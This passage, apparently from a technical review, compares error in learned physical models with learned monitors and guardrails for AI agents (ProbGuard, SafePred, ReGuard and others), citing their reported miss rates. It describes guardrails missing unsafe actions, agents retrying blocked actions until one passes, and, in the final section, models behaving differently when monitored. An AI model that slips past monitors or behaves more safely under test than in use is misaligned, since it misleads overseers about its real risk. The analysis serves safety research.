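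A symplectic model can't reproduce the way friction shrinks areas in phase space, so its error on systems with friction is in the other direction. *CoSynFlow* (2026) finds that this structural error depends only on the amount of damping, whatever the model learns, and removes it by building the right rate of shrinkage into each step. Gruver and colleagues found that Hamiltonian networks without a friction term fitted damped pendulums poorly. On simulated robots with motors and ground contact, these networks did worse than ordinary networks on every system, while the network with only the position–velocity rule did best.

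One compromise is to allow friction but not energy gain. *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models from Imposed Structure* (Wang, Priye and colleagues, 2026) examined this in simulated physical systems, using a model that learns a friction rate that can't be negative. In an electromagnetic cavity, the model learned a rate of 0.481 where the true value was 0.5, and 0.000012 where there was no friction. Without the friction term, it couldn't fit the damped case. When the rate could take either sign, the model learned a slightly negative rate for the frictionless case, which added a small source of energy that wasn't there. But a model that rules out negative friction can't represent a real energy source either, so it would model a growing oscillation as frictionless.

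As with an invariance constraint, it helps to fit the model without the restriction first. A rate that is negative by much more than its statistical error is evidence of an outside source, while a tiny negative rate may only be noise.

### Energy levels and obstacles

If the real system conserves energy, a model with the right structure can't produce a false spiral, and a bound on its gradient error gives a margin that holds for all time. If friction is present and the port-Hamiltonian form is correct, energy can't grow without an input. Neither guarantee determines the energy of a given state.

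Consider a frictionless weight with two resting points, at $q = -1$ and $q = 1$, and the energy

$$H = \tfrac12\,p^2 + \tfrac14\,(q^2 - 1)^2 .$$

The weight needs an energy of 0.25 to get over the hump between the two wells. A weight at $q = -1$ with momentum 0.72 has an energy of 0.259, so it crosses. If the learned hump has a height of 0.27, the model wrongly predicts that the weight stays on the left, even though both the model and the real system conserve energy exactly.

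In *Improving Hamiltonian Learning through Local Energy Decomposition*, Li, Yang and Allen-Blanchette (2026) point out that neural networks tend to smooth out fine detail, including in a learned energy. This makes errors of this sort plausible, because smoothing could close a narrow gap in an energy barrier through which the real system escapes. They reduced this smoothing by building the energy from separate terms for each local interaction, which made derivatives and long predictions more accurate.

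The energy certificate also can't reveal an input with the reversed effect, because it treats pushes in opposite directions alike.

Obstacles are usually not part of the energy function. If the map shows a wall at $q = 1.2$, the oscillator is judged safe up to an energy of 0.72. If the wall is actually at 1.1, the limit is 0.605, and an oscillator with an energy of 0.65 hits the wall on its first swing, even though it follows the equations of motion exactly.

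## Whether similar failures threaten the oversight of AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Several research groups oversee agents with a monitor that uses a learned model of what the agent or its surroundings will do next. The monitor checks a safety property on this model and intervenes when the property fails, much as a safety filter overrides a driver. As in physical systems, the property can hold on the model but fail in reality. Researchers have measured some of the resulting errors in AI agents, but have only inferred others from physical systems so far.

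### Markov models fitted to agent logs

A *Markov chain* describes a system as a list of states with a fixed probability for each move between them. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, fit such a chain to an agent's logs. Their running example is a household agent that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. ProbGuard works in four steps:

1. An engineer chooses yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. The answers together make up the state.
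2. The software runs the agent repeatedly and counts the moves between states. In the example, the estimated probability that the agent turns on the stove from the starting state is 31/184, or about 17%.
3. A program called a *model checker* computes, for every state, the probability that the chain never reaches an unsafe state.
4. While the agent works, the monitor looks up this probability for the current state and intervenes if it is below a threshold.

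The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) classifies this as probabilistic model checking because the result is the probability of reaching an unsafe state rather than a yes or no.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested the monitor ProbGuard on simulated household tasks. When the probability of staying safe fell below a threshold, ProbGuard either halted the agent or added a warning to its prompt.

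| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Halt below 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Halt below 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Halt below 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Halt below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn below 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

With the lowest threshold, the unsafe rate fell by little more than a quarter, so in most dangerous runs the monitor reacted too late or not at all. The strictest setting prevented 94% of the unsafe runs but reduced the number of tasks the agent completed by more than four-fifths. Warnings were a better compromise between safety and task completion. The monitor takes little time to run, because it can compute the probabilities in advance and look them up in under 50 milliseconds.

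ProbGuard also monitored Apollo, a self-driving system without a language model, in seven simulated scenarios that all ended in a violation. With a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms and gave a warning before every violation, although three of the seven warnings came less than a second ahead. With a threshold of 0.7, the longest lead time rose to 38.7 seconds, but the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe recording, so its alarms did not distinguish safe runs from unsafe ones.

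Each chain came from only 30 recorded runs. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues calculate that certifying the household models to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, would take between 530 and about 100,000 runs. For driving, a weaker guarantee would take 185 to 1,016 runs. The stronger guarantee is out of reach there because the car stays in the same state for more than 99.9% of steps, and tiny errors in the rare moves between states can cause large errors in the long-run probability. The measure of this amplification was at most 481 for the household models and between 10 million and 100 million for driving.

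Even with enough runs, the guarantee would cover only errors in the estimated probabilities. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues acknowledge that it does not cover a poor choice of states, and their example has this weakness. All three questions have the same answers for an agent that left the kitchen one minute ago and one that left nine minutes ago, so the chain assigns them the same risk, although the second has almost no time left to return.

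*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) updates its model of an agent while the agent works. The model is a *Markov decision process*, which separates the agent's choice of action from the uncertain outcome of that action. In the main example, where an agent repairs software bugs, the monitor translates each tool call into a move between states such as "collect information" and "try to fix the bug", then updates the probabilities of these moves. For instance, after forming a hypothesis, the agent searches the code base with a probability of 75%. A model checker uses the probabilities to compute the chance of success and the expected number of steps. AgentGuard is a proof of concept with no published error rates, and developers have to define the states by hand.

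Updating the model helps when an agent's behaviour drifts, but the log may not yet contain a rare dangerous move. A move with a probability of 0.003 per attempt has a 5% chance of never occurring in 1,000 attempts, and a model based on observed frequencies would then assign it zero probability.

### A small error over 50 steps

Suppose every step of a task has the same probability $p$ of an unsafe action, independent of the other steps. Over $n$ steps, the probability of at least one unsafe action is

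$$1 - (1-p)^n .$$

If the fitted model has a per-step risk of $p = 0.001$, the risk over 50 steps is 4.9%, and the agent meets a 10% limit. If the true value is 0.003, the risk is 13.9%, and the agent should have failed. A one-step error of 0.002 is therefore enough to make an unsafe agent appear safe. If the two values were swapped, a safe agent would be wrongly judged unsafe. The 10% limit corresponds to a per-step risk of about 0.0021, only 0.0011 above the model's estimate.

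Accuracy per step would not reveal the problem, because even in the riskier case a monitor that labelled every step safe would be right 99.7% of the time. A small number of complete runs can also mislead. An agent with a true risk of 13.9% per run has a 19% chance of failing in at most two of 30 runs, which would suggest a risk below 10%. With 300 runs, the chance of such a mistake falls to about 2%.

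Real steps are rarely independent, since a misunderstanding early in a task can affect everything after it. Adding up the per-step risks gives an upper limit on the total risk however the steps are correlated, 5% for the lower value and 15% for the higher one. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) computes limits of this type for security rules with uncertain parts, such as a detector of personal data that sometimes fails. These limits don't assume independence, but they are only as accurate as the failure rates used to compute them.

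### Guardrails that predict an action's consequences

A *predictive guardrail* predicts how a proposed action will affect the agent's surroundings, whereas a Markov chain predicts the agent's behaviour. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents a predictive guardrail for agents that operate a computer. It gives the example of an agent that changes the system's version of Python to make a project run. The project then runs, but other software that depends on the old version breaks.

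Before each action, SafePred sends a general-purpose language model the current screen contents, the action, the task, the plan, the latest steps and a list of safety policies. The model describes in words what will change on the screen and how the action will affect the rest of the task, and lists the policies the action would violate. If the resulting risk score is too high, the agent receives an explanation and must propose a different action. Chen and colleagues ask the model for a single judgment about long-term effects because they consider step-by-step predictions unreliable. *SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to phone apps and also screens the user's instruction.

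On OS-Harm, a set of desktop tasks, SafePred raised the share of tasks that complied with the safety policies from 87% to 99%, and the share completed from 22% to 35%. On WASP, where web pages contain planted malicious instructions, compliance rose from 55% to 98%. With SafePred, the agent used almost twice as many tokens (the units of text that language models process) and took three times as long.

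The evidence on delayed harm is much weaker than these figures suggest. Chen and colleagues classify 44 OS-Harm tasks as long-term risks. As judged by a language model, the agent complied on 41 of them with no guardrail and on all 44 with SafePred, an improvement of three tasks.

Chen and colleagues also had SafePred label individual steps in recorded runs. It was right on 90.6% of the steps and wrongly flagged 4.5% of the safe ones. They give no false safe rate, but it must be above the overall error rate of 9.4%, because the error rate on safe steps was below that. If one step in five was unsafe, SafePred missed 29% of the unsafe steps.

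In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined where such guardrails go wrong. They tested four agents on digital office work and simulated household tasks, first without predictions and then with a guardrail that checked eligible actions and blocked those it predicted to be unsafe. Each pair in the table shows the result without and then with the guardrail. Office scores run from 0 to 100.

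| Agent | Office work: keeping to safety limits | Office work: completion | Household tasks confirmed safe and successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

The guardrail made all four agents safer at office work, but only one did better on the household tasks. Token use rose by a factor of 6.3 for office work and 3.2 for household tasks. When the agents could choose whether to consult the predictions, they did so in 25% to 47% of the office tasks, and safety scores rose for two agents and fell for the other two.

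Zhao and colleagues then tested the predictions alone by having seven language models predict risks in recorded runs. Overall accuracy was often fairly high even when a model missed many risky actions, because most actions were harmless. Several models found far fewer risks when they had to look beyond the next action.

In one experiment, the researchers ran each proposed action in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment, and gave the Qwen agent's guardrail the actual result instead of a prediction. The safety score was 84.7, about the same as the 85.1 with ordinary predictions, which suggests that one-step prediction errors were not the main problem. Replacing the guardrail's explanations with irrelevant text raised the safety score by 3.5 points but lowered task completion by about 10 points. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from interrupting the agent, whatever the prediction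 contains.

Correct dynamics remove an entire source of error from a physical safety filter, but in the sandbox test, correct predictions for single actions did not prevent most of the remaining violations. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to later decisions that did not take the results of earlier checks into account. The test covered one step at a time, so it does not show how much accurate long-range predictions would help.

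### Barriers and reachability values for language models

*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) applies the reachability value function to language-model agents almost unchanged. Its guardrail, ReGuard, is a small language model that takes a text description of the situation and estimates the worst future safety margin after each possible action. The margin is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge for a simulated car, and the budget minus the cart total for a shopping agent. When the estimate for a proposed action is negative, ReGuard substitutes an action of its own.

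In the driving test, the car reached its goal safely in 77% of runs when ReGuard chose the actions, compared with 85% for a controller that knew the exact state. As a monitor, ReGuard correctly accepted 99% of the actions after which its recovery policy could still keep the car safe. It detected only 56% of the others, a false safe rate of 44%. Pandya and colleagues attribute this to the value function overestimating the recovery policy's ability to save the car. ReGuard learned from actual outcomes in the simulator rather than from a learned dynamics model, so these errors come from the learned value function.

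A guardrail trained only to recognise actions that cause an immediate crash did worse, because it reacted when recovery was no longer possible. In the shopping test, ReGuard kept seven of eight carts within budget, compared with five for the same language model without the training. GPT-4o, a much larger model, also kept seven within budget without this training. In a third test, ReGuard gave spoken-style advice to a language model that played a human driver, and the failure rate fell from 55% to 25%. These results all depend on a simulator that reliably detects whether an action ended in harm. Pandya and colleagues state that many tasks for AI agents have no such simulator.

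Other methods work on the language model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute while it writes. Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, learn a reachability value for these activations. A filter does nothing while the value stays above a threshold $\alpha$. Otherwise, it adds to the activations the small change within a fixed radius that raises the value most. *BarrierSteer* (2026) trains classifiers to recognise unsafe activations and uses the classifiers as control barrier functions.

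The dynamics are less of a problem for a language model than for a robot, because the model's own computation determines its next internal state, apart from the random choice of words. The unsafe set is the uncertain part, because only a classifier trained on labelled examples determines where harmful text begins, whereas the edge of a track is at a known position. In *BarrierSteer*, replacing the neural classifiers with linear ones changed the shape of the unsafe set that the barrier was supposed to avoid, and the rate of harmful responses more than tripled.

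In a conversation, the user's replies are also part of the dynamics. *TRACE* (2026) develops one defence for long conversations and describes another, a neural barrier function called NBF-LLM. NBF-LLM represents the conversation so far as a list of numbers and blocks replies that it predicts would lead into the unsafe region. It was trained on adversarial conversations with GPT-3.5-turbo, but *TRACE* applied it to Llama-3.1-8B. A barrier can transfer between models if conversations with them develop in similar ways, but the barrier condition doesn't guarantee that they do.

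### Certifying an AI system against a world model

Some researchers want to prove that an advanced AI system is safe before it acts. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes doing this with three components: a world model that describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification in that world model. Like a barrier function for a learned robot model, the proof may not hold in the real world if the model is wrong. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI to develop the approach, with early applications in bounded areas such as electricity grids.

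The proposals allow for model error. The world model can contain a set of possible dynamics, and the proof must then hold for all of them, as when an engineer tests an invariant set against every model that fits the data. ARIA's design also includes a backup controller that takes over when observations contradict the world model. Both safeguards are sound but have familiar limits. The set of dynamics protects the system only if it includes the true dynamics, and the backup controller takes over only after a prediction has failed.

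Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, proposed a related system called Scientist AI in 2025 and founded the non-profit LawZero to build it. Scientist AI would form theories that explain the data and answer questions with calibrated uncertainty, including how likely another AI's proposed action is to cause harm. It would not pursue goals in the world. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), by Bengio and colleagues, describes the mathematical basis for such a guardrail as a search for a cautious hypothesis that is still plausible given the data.

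The 50-step task shows why the caution matters. Suppose that, given the data, a per-step risk of 0.001 has a weight of 90% and a per-step risk of 0.003 has a weight of 10%. The weighted average risk over the task is 5.8%, which passes a limit of 10%. Under the higher-risk hypothesis the risk over the task is 13.9%, so a guardrail that treats this hypothesis as plausible blocks the task. If the true per-step risk is 0.01 and no hypothesis allows for it, neither calculation gives a valid bound.

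Critics doubt that anyone can write an adequate world model for the most important dangers. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols rather than to the physical world, and that threats involving biology or human society are too complex to model in enough detail. It would also be hard to measure the starting conditions accurately enough. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour, reaches the compatible conclusion that formal checks can give strong guarantees, but only where their criteria, state estimates and assumptions about the dynamics fit the task.

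Learned world models make checking cheaper and easier to repeat, but they make the result less credible. Wan and colleagues describe evaluations in which a robot performs its task inside a generated video. If the video shows success where the real robot would have failed, the robot's controller looks better than it is. In their survey of world-model safety, Wang and colleagues add that such an evaluation has little value unless the world model is independent enough of the system it judges. A world model and an agent trained on the same data can make the same mistakes.

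The criticism is strongest for an agent that deals with people and software across the open internet, and weaker for an electricity grid, where engineers already have good equations and can measure how far the grid's behavior departs from them. A guarantee for such a narrow system would be useful, but it would not be evidence that one is possible for a general agent.

### Which failures carry over to AI agents

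Zhao and colleagues measured two failures in AI agents that are also known from physical systems. Good average accuracy can hide missed dangers, and predictions of risk tend to get worse over longer horizons. A compressed state always loses safety information when two situations share that state but differ in danger, as with the agent that left the kitchen one or nine minutes ago. How often this loss causes accidents is unknown.

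The concern that repeated attempts select for the guardrail model's errors rests mostly on inference. An agent that revises a blocked action until the guardrail accepts it may end up with an unsafe action that the guardrail misses. If the guardrail misses 10% of unsafe actions, with independent errors, and the agent keeps proposing unsafe actions, the probability that at least one of the first five gets through is 41%. Feedback can reduce this risk, because a clear explanation can lead the agent to a safe action on the second attempt. SafePred's results suggest that this often happens, but they do not separate the benefit of feedback from the effect of repeated attempts.

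The monitor's interventions should also shift the data, as a safety filter's do for a robot. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues record all their runs before the monitor is active and don't update the chain afterwards. Once the monitor adds a warning to the prompt, the agent receives text that did not appear in those runs, so the old probabilities may no longer describe its behavior. A simple test would be to fit a chain to runs with warnings, but the ProbGuard experiments do not include this.

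### Where the comparison breaks down

Much of the mathematics for physical systems relies on smoothness. If a robot's velocity changes slowly from place to place, a measurement at one state limits the possible error at nearby states. Text and software lack this smoothness. Deleting one file can be harmless while deleting another, whose path differs by one character, destroys a database, so an engineer can't infer that a command is safe because a similar one was. A Markov chain doesn't require smoothness because it treats each state separately, but it then needs data for every state.

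Unsafe sets are often vague too. A budget of 50 dollars is precise, but "do not disclose sensitive information" leaves many cases open. Chen and colleagues found that SafePred's failures often came from policies that did not distinguish harmful signs from harmless ones clearly enough. In such cases, the verdict can be wrong even if the model predicts the next screen perfectly.

The third gap is that the error bounds available for an agent are statistical. They assume that future runs resemble the recorded ones and that the chosen states contain everything relevant. A margin calculated from such a bound protects against sampling error but not against a new kind of task. With a robot, physics limits acceleration and friction, and an engineer can use measurements to justify a worst-case error.

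AI agents are easier to oversee in some ways. Software can often run an action in a sandbox first and discard the result, as Zhao and colleagues did, but a real car's collision can't be undone. Many digital tasks can also wait while a person decides, so a false unsafe verdict may only cause a delay. But as Pandya and colleagues point out, refusing to act is dangerous when the agent is already steering a car toward an obstacle.

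### Agents that behave differently under test

An AI agent, unlike a cart's brakes, may behave differently when it is being tested. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models sometimes change their behaviour depending on whether they are being monitored. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports from tests of new models that several properties monitoring depends on are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some of them are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

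Suppose an agent has a per-step risk of 0.001 during testing and 0.003 in ordinary use. A Markov chain fitted to the test runs predicts a risk of 4.9% over 50 steps, while the real risk is 13.9%. More test runs make the estimate more precise but don't bring it closer to 13.9%, because the agent behaves more safely in all of them than it does in use. The sample sizes that Wang, Poskitt and colleagues calculate, and the guarantees of ordinary conformal prediction, assume that the agent behaves the same way in testing and in use.

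AISI's findings concern monitors that read an agent's actions and written reasoning, so extending them to fitted Markov chains and predictive guardrails is an inference. Someone could detect the difference in the example from logs of ordinary use, but only if they can recognise the unsafe steps, which would be about three in every thousand at a per-step risk of 0.003.
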